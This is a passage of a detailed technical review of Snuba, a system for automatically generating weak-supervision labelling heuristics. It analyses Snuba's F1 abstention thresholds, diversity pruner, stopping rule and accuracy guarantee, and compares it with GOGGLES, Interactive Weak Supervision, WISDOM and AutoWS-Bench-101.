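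F1 can't exceed 1, so the bar is never higher than 50 percent. With two classes, this is a very low bar. A coin flip is right half the time, so F1 favours abstaining only where the heuristic does worse than a coin. And where that is true, reversing the heuristic's votes would be better still. If it reversed its 15 least confident votes in the example, 12 of them would be right, and F1 would rise to 0.84 with no abstentions at all. (A coin would get 3 or fewer right out of 15 less than 2 percent of the time, so small groups of votes this bad do turn up by luck when a program tries hundreds of candidates.)

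Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a closely related result for ordinary F1, which counts correct labels only for the positive class. They assume that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 70 percent of the examples given a probability of 0.7 are positive. The threshold that maximises F1 is then half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5.

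They also point out an odd consequence, which carries over to Snuba. An F1 threshold rises with the classifier's overall performance, whereas a threshold that depends only on the costs of different errors stays fixed. Under F1, a worse heuristic therefore has less reason to abstain. Suppose a heuristic is right 35 percent of the time on a group of examples. If its F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40 percent and it should abstain on them. If its F1 is 0.6, the threshold is 30 percent and it should label them.

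When rules test for single words, maximising F1 can select a very different rule from the one a person would write. Suppose the task is to tell romances from action films by their plot summaries, and the seed set has 50 of each. Ten summaries contain the word "wedding", and nine of those are romances. The other 90 are 41 romances and 49 action films. A person would write a rule that labels a film a romance if "wedding" appears and otherwise abstains. That rule would be right 9 times out of 10, with an F1 of 0.16. A decision stump that also labels every film without a wedding "action" would be right 58 times out of 100, but maximising F1 selects it because its F1 is 0.58.

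Abstaining could never raise a stump's F1 score if Snuba fitted the stump and chose its β on the same seed examples, because the stump predicts the majority label on each side of the split and so is right at least half the time there. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers can be wrong more than half the time in some low-confidence ranges, so abstaining sometimes raises their F1 scores.

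The range of β that the program searches therefore matters. Fast Forward Labs gives the range as 0 to 0.5. If an implementation started at 0.25 instead, every heuristic would abstain whenever p was between 0.25 and 0.75, even if abstaining less would give a higher F1.

### Choosing a heuristic that covers new ground

The pruner considers both a candidate's F1 and how much its coverage differs from that of the heuristics already chosen. Choosing by F1 alone would often add a near-copy of an existing heuristic. For example, if area is the best primitive, perimeter is probably second best, and for the same tumours.

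Let A be the set of unlabelled examples that the candidate labels, and B the set that at least one chosen heuristic already labels. The Jaccard distance between them is

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The pruner picks the candidate with the highest weighted average of F1 and J, which *Rule-Enhanced Active Learning for Semi-Automated Weak Supervision* writes as w × F1 + (1 − w) × J.

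Suppose the existing heuristics label 5,000 of the 9,800 unlabelled tumours, the two terms have equal weight, and each candidate has the same coverage on the seed set as on the unlabelled data.

| Candidate | Labels given | Of these, newly covered | Accuracy | F1 | J | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 5,880 | 1,000 | 85% | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Different | 3,920 | 3,000 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
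| Tiny | 98 | 0 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The second candidate scores highest, as intended, even though it is less accurate than the first. But the third candidate also scores higher than the first, although it labels no new tumours. This happens because the Jaccard distance J is only a rough measure of new coverage. It is large whenever two sets differ greatly in size, even if one contains the other. This may seldom cause trouble in practice, because choosing β by F1 tends to remove candidates with tiny coverage before they reach the pruner.

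This kind of diversity also gives the label model fewer agreements from which to estimate accuracy. If the pruner succeeded completely, no two heuristics would overlap and there would be no agreements at all. J also doesn't measure whether two heuristics make the same mistakes where they do overlap.

Picking the best of many candidates on a small seed set also overstates the winner's accuracy. If 385 candidates voted independently and at random on 200 seed tumours, the best would typically get about 121 right, or 60 percent. Snuba's candidates are not independent, which reduces the effect, but Snuba also fits them to the same seed labels, which increases it. Fast Forward Labs called Snuba promising but wondered how well rules from a small labelled set would carry over to a large unlabelled one.

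### Results on eight tasks

Varma and Ré tested Snuba on three image tasks, three text tasks and two that combined different kinds of data. For each task, they trained an end model on Snuba's labels and compared it with the same kind of model trained on other labels. The last column of the table gives the difference in F1 from a model trained with heuristics that people had written, except for the tweets, where the comparison is with labels from crowd workers.

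| Task | Seed examples | Unlabelled examples | End model's F1 with Snuba | Difference from people's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive bone tumours in X-rays | 200 | 400 | 71.55 | +9.13 |
| Malignant tumours in mammograms | 186 | 1,488 | 74.54 | +9.74 |
| Cycling in photographs (Visual Genome) | 429 | 903 | 56.83 | +6.38 |
| People in captioned photographs (MS-COCO) | 6,693 | 26,772 | 69.52 | +2.79 |
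| Film genre from plot summaries (IMDb) | 284 | 1,136 | 62.47 | +3.67 |
| Positive or negative tweets | 123 | 14,551 | 78.84 | +13.80 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases (CDR) | 888 | 8,268 | 41.56 | −12.24 |
| Component data in technical documents (Hardware) | 100 | 9,646 | 68.47 | −4.75 |

Six of the eight seed sets had fewer than 500 examples. The one for MS-COCO had 6,693, which many teams would consider large enough to train a model on.

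Snuba did better than people's labels on six tasks and worse on two. Its loss of 12.24 points on CDR was larger than any of its gains over hand-written heuristics. It probably did worse there because the people who wrote rules for CDR could look up a chemical and a disease in a database of known effects, and could write patterns that depended on word order, such as a chemical's name followed by "induced" and a disease's name. Snuba's heuristics for text each used a single primitive and no database, and the word "induced" alone doesn't show which of two diseases in a sentence the chemical caused.

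The automated baselines used the same seed sets as Snuba. They included a single decision tree, boosting (which trains a series of small classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong), and semi-supervised learning (which spreads the seed labels to similar unlabelled examples). End models trained on Snuba's labels beat those trained on labels from these methods by up to 14.35 points. They also beat transfer learning, which takes a model trained on other data and adjusts it to the seed set, by up to 5.74 points. Snuba compared less favourably in later studies with other baselines.

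### Low precision, better end models

This table compares the heuristics themselves on four of the tasks. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent. Both terms have their ordinary meanings here, which concern only the positive class.

| Task | People's heuristics | Snuba's heuristics | End model trained with Snuba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone tumours | 89.5 / 18.7 | 33.8 / 29.7 | 58.9 / 91.2 |
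| Visual Genome | 98.3 / 21.1 | 48.1 / 44.2 | 41.3 / 90.9 |
| MS-COCO | 63.7 / 12.9 | 29.4 / 41.5 | 55.8 / 92.2 |
| IMDb | 76.2 / 11.9 | 48.0 / 45.5 | 45.4 / 100 |

(For Snuba's heuristics on MS-COCO, the paper prints an F1 of 24.41. A precision of 29.4 and a recall of 41.5 give about 34.4, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

When people's heuristics gave a positive label, they were right far more often than Snuba's, but they found at most about a fifth of the positive examples. This fits how each kind of heuristic is made. People write rules for the cases they are sure of, like the rule about weddings, and leave the rest unlabelled. Snuba's threshold favours labelling any example with a better than even chance of being right, and its pruner favours heuristics that label examples no other heuristic does.

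For every 1,000 films of the positive genre in the IMDb task, people's heuristics would give about 120 correct positive labels and 40 wrong ones. Snuba's would give about 450 correct ones and 490 wrong ones. With Snuba, the end model gets nearly four times as many correct positive labels, but also about thirteen times as many mistakes. Whether it gains overall depends, as in co-training, on whether the mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern it can learn.

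Varma and Ré attribute Snuba's advantage over people to higher recall, and the table supports this. But a model can get high recall and a decent F1 by labelling almost everything positive. On IMDb, the end model found every positive film, and 45.4 percent of the films it labelled positive were correct. If that is also the share of positive films in the test set, a model that labelled every film positive would get the same F1, 62.47, without having learned anything. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that can't tell the classes apart maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. So the gain of 3.67 points on IMDb is weak evidence that the model learned to recognise genres from Snuba's labels. The results for bone tumours and MS-COCO are stronger evidence of learning, because the end model had much higher precision than the heuristics, and higher recall too.

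### What abstention and diversity contributed

Varma and Ré also removed parts of Snuba to see how much each contributed. Letting heuristics abstain, instead of making them label every example, improved F1 by up to 20.69 points. Including the Jaccard distance in the pruner's score improved F1 by up to 18.20 points. These are the largest gains on any single task, so the typical gain was smaller.

The benefit from abstaining is surprising, given how rarely abstaining raises F1 as defined. The two findings are compatible because the F1 criterion measures one heuristic by itself, while the ablation measures how abstentions affect the whole system. A heuristic that labels everything adds barely informed votes on thousands of examples that another heuristic could have labelled well. Abstaining on those examples lowers the heuristic's own F1 but may improve the merged labels. This suggests that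 Snuba might do better with a stricter threshold than the one that maximises each heuristic's F1, though the best threshold would probably differ between tasks.

The two components also depend on each other. If every heuristic labelled every example, A and B would always be the same set, so the Jaccard distance would be 0 and the pruner would choose by F1 alone.

Abstaining can hurt when there are only about as many unlabelled examples as seed examples. When all the heuristics abstain on an example, it drops out of the end model's training data. If they leave 40 percent of 10,000 images unlabelled, the end model still has 6,000 to learn from, and cleaner labels are probably worth the loss. With only 200 images, the same rate would leave 120, and the model may do better with noisier labels on all 200. Snuba is meant for cases where unlabelled data are plentiful, so this limits where it is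 useful more than it counts against the design.

### What Snuba can't learn from its seed set

People still have to choose the primitives, and Varma and Ré acknowledge that these limit how good Snuba's heuristics can be. If the only primitive for the tumours were the patient's age, and age had little to do with whether a tumour was aggressive, no threshold would give good labels. Choosing primitives takes less work for text, since software can list the words in a document without a specialist's help. For images, somebody has to decide that area and edge smoothness are worth measuring, and write or find software to measure them.

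The Snuba paper also lists the system's lack of outside knowledge as a disadvantage compared with people. An expert may know of rare but reliable clues that appear in the seed set once or not at all.

Varma and Ré give an example of a seed set that doesn't resemble the unlabelled data, in which the seed images show tumours from one angle and the unlabelled images show them from another. The same tumour could then have a different measured area in each set, and an area threshold of 210 would pick out the wrong tumours among the unlabelled images.

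## Snuba's stopping rule and what it proves

If the camera angle changes, a rule could be right on 75 percent of the seed tumours but only 30 percent of the unlabelled ones. Luck can cause a smaller gap, as with the best of the 385 random candidates. The risk is greater in Snuba's later rounds, which have fewer seed examples to fit. With 20 tumours and ten meaningless yes-or-no features, each of which can count as a sign of either class, the best feature will get at least 14 tumours right about 70 percent of the time.

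Snuba has to detect such failures without the true labels of the unlabelled examples. Its stopping rule compares each heuristic's accuracy on the seed set with the label model's estimate of that heuristic's accuracy, and ends the loop when the two differ too much.

### How a bad heuristic passes for a good one

Here is a case with three heuristics that never abstain and err independently, on tumours split evenly between the classes.

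| Heuristic | Seed accuracy α̂ | True accuracy α* | Label model's estimate α̃ | Gap between α̂ and α̃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge smoothness | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Area | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Brightness | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The votes fit the true accuracies and their mirror image equally well. A label model built to assume that most heuristics beat chance will select the mirror image, so it rates the two harmful rules as better than chance and the useful one as worse. The merged labels are then right on about 26 percent of the tumours, much worse than chance.

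The seed labels reveal the problem, because the edge rule's accuracy on them is 0.70, while the label model estimates it at 0.40. A large gap is a sign that something is wrong with the set of heuristics, but it is a poor guide to which one is responsible, since the edge rule is the best of the three.

### The test

After each round, Snuba's verifier compares α̂ with α̃ for every heuristic chosen so far. If the largest gap exceeds a tolerance ε, the loop ends and Snuba keeps the previous round's labels. With ε at 0.2, the set in the table would end the loop.

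Snuba's stopping test can end the loop even when a new heuristic's accuracy is well above one half, for example when its seed accuracy is 0.95 and its estimated accuracy is 0.70. The test doesn't compare either figure with chance, although the blog summary of Varma and Ré's paper describes Snuba as adding heuristics until a new one seems to do worse than chance. That description is roughly right about the test's purpose.

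The test can also catch heuristics that share their errors. In the earlier example of two size rules that always vote together, the label model estimated their accuracy at 100 percent when it was 70 percent. A representative seed set would show a gap of about 0.30 between the estimated and measured accuracy.

Snuba ends the whole loop after one failed test, even if the pruner's second choice would have passed. Some descriptions of Snuba leave the test out. The documentation for *Reef* describes the loop without it, and *Learning to Robustly Aggregate Labeling Functions for Semi-supervised Data Programming* (2021), which uses Snuba to generate heuristics, describes the loop as ending when the labelled set runs out or the program reaches a limit on rounds. Results that other researchers report for Snuba may therefore come from runs without the stopping rule.

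### Deriving the guarantee

By Proposition 1 in the Snuba paper, if the largest gap is at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every α̃ is within γ of the corresponding true accuracy α*. The user chooses γ, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the acceptable chance of failure. The proof has three steps.

The first is the triangle inequality. For heuristic i,

|α*ᵢ − α̃ᵢ| ≤ |α*ᵢ − α̂ᵢ| + |α̂ᵢ − α̃ᵢ|

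The first term on the right is the sampling error of the seed set, which nobody can measure. Snuba can measure the second term, and the test keeps it at or below ε.

The second step is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from its expected value. If heuristic i labels N seed examples, then for any margin s,

P(|α*ᵢ − α̂ᵢ| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−2Ns²)

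The third is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances. With M heuristics, the chance that any seed accuracy is off by more than s is at most 2M exp(−2Ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives

s = √(log(2M/δ) / (2N))

where log is the natural logarithm. The total error is then at most ε + s, so to keep it within γ the user sets

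ε = γ − √(log(2M/δ) / (2N))

The proposition requires each heuristic to label at least N examples. These must be seed examples for the second step to work, because α̂ is an average over the seed set. The area rule labels 60 of the 200 seed tumours and perhaps 2,940 of the 9,800 unlabelled ones. With ten heuristics and δ = 0.05, s is 0.22 if N is 60, whereas wrongly taking N to be 2,940 would give 0.03.

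The derivation doesn't depend on how the label model works. As long as the gap is small, the bound holds even if the heuristics share errors, the label model is badly wrong about their independence, or α̃ is a guess.

This generality weakens the result. The same argument shows that α̂ is within s of α*, and s is never larger than γ, so the proposition gives a tighter guarantee for the seed accuracies than for the label model's estimates. With plenty of unlabelled data and heuristics that err independently, the label model's estimates may well be more accurate, but this proof can't show it. It shows only that those estimates are close to the seed accuracies.

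### Why one version has M²

The formula above covers a single round. Snuba adds one heuristic per round, so a set of M heuristics takes M rounds, and the guarantee could fail in any of them. The probability of failure in each round is at most 2M exp(−2Ns²), so the probability of at least one failure across all M rounds is at most M times that, or 2M² exp(−2Ns²).

This seems more cautious than necessary. A heuristic's true accuracy and its accuracy on a fixed seed set don't change after Snuba adds it. Only α̃ changes from round to round, and the triangle inequality holds for any α̃. If all M seed accuracies are within s of the true accuracies, they are within s in every round, so a single M is enough. M then has to be the largest number of heuristics the loop could reach, because the number at which it stops depends on the data.

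### How many seed labels this takes

With ten heuristics, δ = 0.05 and 100 labelled seed examples per heuristic, s is 0.173, so γ must be larger than 0.173 for ε to be positive.

A slightly larger γ doesn't help much. At γ = 0.2, ε is 0.027. With 100 seed examples, the seed accuracy of a heuristic that is right 80 percent of the time has a standard error of 0.04. Even if the label model knew all ten true accuracies, the chance that all ten gaps would be below 0.027 is about one in a thousand, treating the ten as independent. For a perfect label model to pass 95 percent of the time, ε would have to be about 0.11 and γ therefore about 0.28. The guarantee would then allow a heuristic with an estimated accuracy of 0.75 to have a true accuracy of 0.47, which is worse than chance.

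Reducing s to 0.1 takes 415 labelled seed examples per heuristic under the bound with M², or 300 with a single M. The next table applies the M² version to the seed sets from Varma and Ré's experiments, again with ten heuristics and δ = 0.05.

| Task | Seed examples | s if each heuristic labels them all | s if each labels 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 100 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Tweets | 123 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
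| Mammograms | 186 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Bone tumours | 200 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| IMDb | 284 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Visual Genome | 429 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| CDR | 888 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MS-COCO | 6,693 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Five of the eight seed sets contain fewer than 415 examples. On Visual Genome, every heuristic would have to label 97 percent of the seed examples to reach 415, so it could rarely abstain. Only MS-COCO has enough seed labels for a tight guarantee even when the heuristics abstain often.

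Abstaining is meant to make Snuba's heuristics more accurate, but each abstention on a seed example lowers N and weakens the guarantee. A rule that labels only 20 seed examples and gets 19 right may be excellent, but the bound guarantees almost nothing about its accuracy.

More seed labels would shrink s, but they may not improve the results. On images of handwritten digits, *AutoWS-Bench-101* (2022) found that Snuba did no better with 1,000 labels than with 100.

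### What happened when the rule stopped the loop

Varma and Ré report that the rule stopped the loop at the 8th heuristic on bone tumours and at the 12th on IMDb. Leaving the rule out lowered F1 by 3.70 to 7.09 points. This drop is smaller than the largest losses from removing abstention or diversity, but it still matters, and it is good evidence that adding too many heuristics can make Snuba's labels worse.

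It is weaker evidence for the proposition, because any sensible limit on the number of heuristics might have prevented some of the same damage. A comparison with a fixed limit of, say, ten would separate the benefit of this test from the benefit of stopping early. The guarantee also could not have been tight in either run. Even with no abstentions, the M² bound gives an s of at least 0.14 for 8 heuristics and 200 seed examples, and at least 0.12 for 12 heuristics and 284 seed examples. The test may work well as a practical warning sign on seed sets that are too small for the theorem to guarantee much.

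### The seed examples do two jobs

Hoeffding's inequality, as used in the proof, applies to a heuristic chosen without looking at the examples it is scored on. But Snuba fits, tunes and selects its heuristics on the seed set, then measures α̂ on the same set. The formula for s includes M, the number of heuristics Snuba kept, but has no term for the hundreds of candidates it rejected. So the guarantee doesn't hold as stated for heuristics generated this way.

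Using the same labels in several stages can greatly inflate measured accuracy. Suppose we have 200 seed tumours and 100 features that are pure noise. If we reverse every feature that agrees with the seed labels less than half the time and then let all 100 vote, the majority vote will be right on about 71 percent of the seed tumours and 50 percent of new ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule fixed in advance would have less than a one in ten million chance of a gap that large. Snuba's rounds have a similar structure because each one reuses seed labels that shaped earlier rounds.

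The simplest remedy is to split the seed set, generating heuristics from one half and using the other half only to compute α̂. Snuba can still check the second half after every round. As long as these checks only decide when to stop the loop, the first half and the unlabelled data determine the whole sequence of heuristics that Snuba would generate, so the original bound applies with M as the maximum number of rounds.

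The drawback is that both halves are small. With 200 seed tumours, each half has 100, and a heuristic that labels 30 percent of the scoring half has an N of 30. For ten heuristics, s is then 0.32. The heuristics would probably be worse too, because Snuba would fit them to half as many examples.

Another remedy is to use the whole seed set for both jobs and prove a bound that holds for every rule Snuba could have chosen. For example, if each rule splits the tumours at one of 20 preset thresholds on one of ten primitives, it can vote +1, vote −1 or abstain on each side of the split. Excluding rules that always abstain, there are at most 10 × 20 × 8 = 1,600 rules, and this number replaces M in the union bound. If the chosen rules label all 200 seed tumours, s is 0.17, compared with 0.12 for ten rules fixed in advance. Searching increases s only modestly because the number of rules appears only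 inside a logarithm.

Real decision stumps can put the threshold anywhere, so there are infinitely many of them and the union bound doesn't apply directly. The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* solve this in the usual way, by imagining a second sample of the same size. The chance that some rule's error rate on the first sample is off by more than t is at most twice the chance that some rule's error rates on the two samples differ by more than t/2. The union bound then needs to cover only the different sets of votes that the rules can produce on the two samples. On 400 tumours, a threshold on area can produce at most 800 such sets, counting both directions.

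The standard form of this argument has much worse constants. For 200 seed tumours, ten primitives and stumps that never abstain, it allows an error of 0.73, which is too large to be useful. This is a worst-case bound, and the real error is likely to be far smaller. Still, anyone who wants a usable guarantee from a few hundred labels would do better to fix a short list of thresholds before looking at the labels.

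Logistic regression on four primitives needs a larger allowance than a stump because it can fit the seed labels in many more ways. Overfitting is an even greater problem for nearest-neighbour classifiers. If one counts a seed tumour as its own nearest neighbour, it can classify every seed example correctly whatever the labels are, and α̂ then contains no information about its true accuracy.

Adaptive data analysis studies the general problem of when to trust answers from a dataset if each question depends on earlier answers. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) proves that the answers stay representative if each query uses a random subsample of the data and outputs only a few bits. Intuitively, a coarse answer based on a few random examples reveals little about the rest of the dataset, so later questions can't be tailored to its quirks. One of the paper's two main applications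 is to statistical queries, which compute an average over the data, such as the share of examples that a rule labels correctly.

Snuba as designed doesn't meet these conditions, because it passes complete seed examples with their labels back to the synthesiser. A modified version might meet them if it fitted each stump to a small random subsample and output only which of 200 preset stumps fitted best, which takes 8 bits. The stumps would be noisier fits, so users would lose some accuracy but get a more trustworthy estimate of it.

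### When the seed set comes from somewhere else

A clean split of the seed set still leaves the assumption that seed and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. If they don't, the seed accuracy converges on the wrong number. Let α′ᵢ be heuristic i's accuracy on the population that the seed set represents. The bound becomes

|α*ᵢ − α̃ᵢ| ≤ |α*ᵢ − α′ᵢ| + s + ε

The first term on the right doesn't shrink as the seed set grows. If 90 percent of large tumours are aggressive in the seed set's hospital and 60 percent are elsewhere, this term is 0.3 for the area rule no matter how many tumours the radiologists label.

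Because α̃ comes from the unlabelled data, the test can sometimes detect such a difference. If the change of hospital affects the area rule but not the others, the area rule will start to disagree with them, its α̃ will fall, and a gap will open.

The test fails if the change affects all the heuristics in the same way. Suppose three independent heuristics are each right on 75 percent of the seed tumours but only 30 percent of the unlabelled ones. A label model that assumes they beat chance will estimate their accuracy on the unlabelled tumours at 70 percent, the mirror image of the true 30 percent. That is 5 points below the seed accuracy, so the loop continues, even though the merged labels are right on only about 22 percent of the unlabelled tumours.

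Hoeffding's inequality also requires the seed examples to be independent. Two hundred images from 50 patients, four from each, contain less information than 200 images from 200 patients. If a heuristic always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, then N is effectively 50, and for ten heuristics s doubles from 0.12 to 0.24.

A hospital can reduce these problems by choosing the seed images at random from the same archive as the unlabelled ones, with one image per patient.

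### Good accuracy estimates can still give bad labels

The abstract of the Snuba paper presents the statistical measure as a guarantee that the loop will end before it degrades the quality of the training labels. The proposition proves only a limit on the error in the estimated accuracies. The abstract of Varma's dissertation, *Programmatic weak supervision to label training data* (2019), is closer to the proposition, claiming theoretical guarantees for the accuracy of the generated supervision sources.

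A small error in every accuracy estimate can reverse the labels. If eleven independent heuristics are each right 55 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 63 percent of the time. If the label model estimates every accuracy at 0.45, each estimate is off by 0.10, which would pass a test with an ε of 0.11. But the label model then counts each vote as evidence for the opposite class, so its labels are right 37 percent of the time. With 1,001 such heuristics, the majority vote would be right 99.9 percent of the time and the label model 0.1 percent.

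*Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (2019) describes a case like this, in a dataset with many heuristics that were only slightly better than chance. A majority vote would nearly always be right on this dataset, but in most training runs the accuracy of Snorkel's label model fell to zero after a few iterations, even though the researchers had started it from favourable values. Requiring every estimate to be above 0.5 would prevent this particular failure, as long as the heuristics do beat chance.

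The accuracy of the merged labels depends on how the heuristics' errors overlap as well as on how accurate each heuristic is. If three heuristics are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8 percent of examples. If their errors overlap in the most damaging way, with exactly two heuristics wrong whenever any is, the vote is wrong on 15 percent, but Proposition 1 does not distinguish this case from the independent one.

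Generated heuristics are especially likely to have overlapping errors. *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* gives the example of finding fire engines with a classifier that recognises trucks of any kind. Some of its errors arise because many trucks are not fire engines, and a second truck classifier would make the same mistakes. Snuba's heuristics are all trained on one seed set, so they can similarly share errors caused by quirks in that set.

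That paper bounds the error of the majority vote itself, without assuming that the labellers' errors are independent. It uses labelled data to estimate each labeller's error rate and unlabelled data to measure how often the labellers disagree, then finds the highest majority-vote error rate consistent with both. For the three heuristics that are right 90 percent of the time, suppose every pair agrees on 82 percent of the examples. The three then make an average of 0.3 errors per example and are not unanimous on 27 percent of examples. The vote can therefore be wrong on at most 3 percent of examples, compared with 15 percent when only the accuracies are known. With real data, the bound would also have to allow for sampling error in both inputs.

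Unlike the 2024 bounds from Lang and colleagues, Snuba's proposition doesn't cover the end model's errors on the true labels, so a user still needs a separate labelled test set to find out how good that model is.

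## Do generated heuristics beat simpler uses of the same labels? 2020 to 2025

A hospital with 200 labelled tumours could train a classifier directly on those labels instead of generating heuristics from them, perhaps starting from a network already trained on millions of other images. This is less work and needs no label model. Generating heuristics is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better results, which it doesn't in most comparisons published since Snuba.

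### GOGGLES: labels from similarity

*GOGGLES* (Das, Gandhi and colleagues, 2019) labels images by how much they resemble each other instead of using heuristics. It compares every pair of images in 50 ways, using a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Each comparison matches a distinctive patch of one image to the most similar patch anywhere in the other. A statistical model then clusters the images while learning which comparisons are informative.

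GOGGLES uses the seed labels only to decide which cluster is which class. Choosing between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1 in a label model is the same problem, and very few labels are enough to solve it. If two clusters match the classes for 80 percent of images, ten seed labels will identify the clusters correctly about 98 percent of the time. GOGGLES never abstains, so its coverage is 100 percent.

On five two-class image tasks with ten seed labels each, GOGGLES labelled 82 percent of images correctly on average, and Snuba 59 percent. End models trained on those labels were 82 percent accurate with GOGGLES and 61 percent with Snuba. Adapting the same pretrained network directly to the ten labels gave 77 percent accuracy, so Snuba did far worse than this simpler method.

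These conditions were hard for Snuba because no measurements such as a tumour's area were available. Its primitives were instead ten numbers summarising the pretrained network's output, as Snuba's developers had advised. Ten labels are also very few for fitting rules. With 100 labels, Snuba's accuracy on pneumonia X-rays rose from 56 to 68 percent, still below the 74 percent GOGGLES had reached with ten.

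### Interactive Weak Supervision: a person judges the rules

*Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) kept the generated rules but replaced the seed labels with a person's opinion of the rules. The person sees a rule, such as "if the review contains this word, label it positive", and says whether it is useful. A group of small neural networks is trained on these answers to predict which of the remaining rules are accurate. The system then selects a rule for the person to judge next, choosing one whose estimated accuracy is uncertain and close to the cutoff of 0.7.

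They also derived a way to rank rules. For m independent heuristics with equal weights, they proved that

P(merged label is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−S² / 2m)

where S is the sum, over all the heuristics, of (2α* − 1) × coverage. With 100 heuristics that are each right 80 percent of the time and label 30 percent of examples, S is 18 and the bound is 80 percent. The bound is loose, since the merged labels would really be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But it suggests scoring each heuristic by (2α* − 1) × coverage, which is the share of examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong.

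By itself, this score has the same fault as Snuba's F1. In the earlier example with 50 romances and 50 action films, the rule that votes only when it finds "wedding" scores 0.08, and the stump that labels everything scores 0.16. The cutoff fixes this. At 0.7, it removes the stump, which is right 58 percent of the time, and keeps the wedding rule.

Nine people with computer science backgrounds tried the system on Amazon and IMDb reviews. After 200 judgements of rules, the system's end models were as good as those trained on about 600 labelled Amazon reviews or more than 1,000 labelled IMDb reviews. Judging a rule was also quicker than labelling a review. At the study's average speeds, 200 judgements take 28 minutes for Amazon, compared with about 1 hour 45 minutes for the equivalent labelling, and 20 minutes for IMDb, compared with nearly 7 hours.

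Snuba lacks knowledge from outside the seed set. The people in this study supplied it, but they could do so only because the rules were about ordinary words. Nobody can judge from experience whether a threshold on one output of a neural network is a sensible way to find tumours.

### WISDOM: using the seed labels again

*Learning to Robustly Aggregate Labeling Functions for Semi-supervised Data Programming* attributes Snuba's poor results to two weaknesses. Snuba generates heuristics from the seed labels but doesn't also train the end model on those labels, and its label model doesn't separate good heuristics from noisy ones well enough. On a dataset of questions, for example, Snuba generated one rule that treats "how" as signalling a request for a description and another that treats "how long" as signalling a request for a number. The question "How long does a dog sleep?" gets both labels,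 although the second rule is clearly better.

The paper's own system, WISDOM, keeps Snuba's generator and gives each heuristic a weight between 0 and 1. It splits the seed set in half. One half, together with the unlabelled data, trains the end model and the label model jointly. After each training step, WISDOM adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the end model's error on the other half. (That half is not a clean check, because the generator has already used the whole seed set.)

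The experiments compared each method with a small neural network trained on the seed labels alone, across six text datasets and two kinds of word features. In all twelve comparisons, Snuba scored lower than the network, by 5.8 to 33.2 points of F1, and WISDOM scored higher, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. A version that reused the seed labels but didn't weight the heuristics beat the network in only five, so the weights matter a good deal.

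These experiments had only about nine unlabelled examples per seed label, which is few for a method that depends on plentiful unlabelled data. Even so, a gain of a few points is small for such a complex method.

### A hundred labels and ten datasets

*AutoWS-Bench-101* is the broadest test of generated heuristics against direct training. It gave Snuba, GOGGLES and an automated version of Interactive Weak Supervision the same 100 labels on each of ten datasets. It ran each method, where possible, with four sets of primitives:

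- the raw data (for text, numbers from the pretrained language model BERT)
- the data's 100 main directions of variation, or principal components
- the outputs of ResNet-18, a network pretrained on photographs
- the scores of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions

The main baseline was logistic regression on the same features and the same 100 labels. The other two were label propagation, which spreads the labels to similar unlabelled examples, and CLIP with no labels, which classifies a photo by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".

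The table gives the best result for each approach, in percent. Label propagation never beat the best logistic regression, so the table leaves it out.

| Dataset | Best generated labels | Their coverage | Best logistic regression | CLIP, no labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 69 | 28 | 80 | 58 |
| Digits warped onto a sphere | 31 | 15 | 25 | 21 |
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 56 | 35 | 73 | 9 |
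| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 79 | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| Heart recordings | 42 | 61 | 47 | not applicable |
| Turbulence in fluids | 98 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Malware (EMBER) | 76 | 100 | 75 | not applicable |
| Spam comments on YouTube | 78 | 100 | 89 | 47 |
| Yelp reviews | 72 | 100 | 79 | 52 |
| IMDb reviews | 61 | 100 | 65 | 50 |

Generated heuristics scored higher on three of the ten datasets: the photographs, the warped digits and, by less than a point, the malware. All three results used features from a pretrained network. On the photographs, Snuba was right 76 percent of the time with CLIP's scores as primitives and 9 percent with principal components, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

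The comparison still favours the heuristics. The table reports the best of up to 16 combinations of method and features for the heuristics, but the best of only four for logistic regression. The accuracies must also leave out unlabelled examples, because a method that labels 28 percent of the digits can't be right on 69 percent of all of them. For every 100 photographs, the best heuristics gave 57 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and left 28 unlabelled. Logistic regression gave 69 correct labels and 31 wrong ones. A larger share of the heuristics' labels were correct, but logistic regression might match that share if its 28 least confident predictions were left out.

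The benchmark may understate the value of the heuristics, because it scored the merged labels without training end models on them, and end models often outperform the heuristics. On fluid turbulence, when neither method used features from a pretrained network, the heuristics reached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression.

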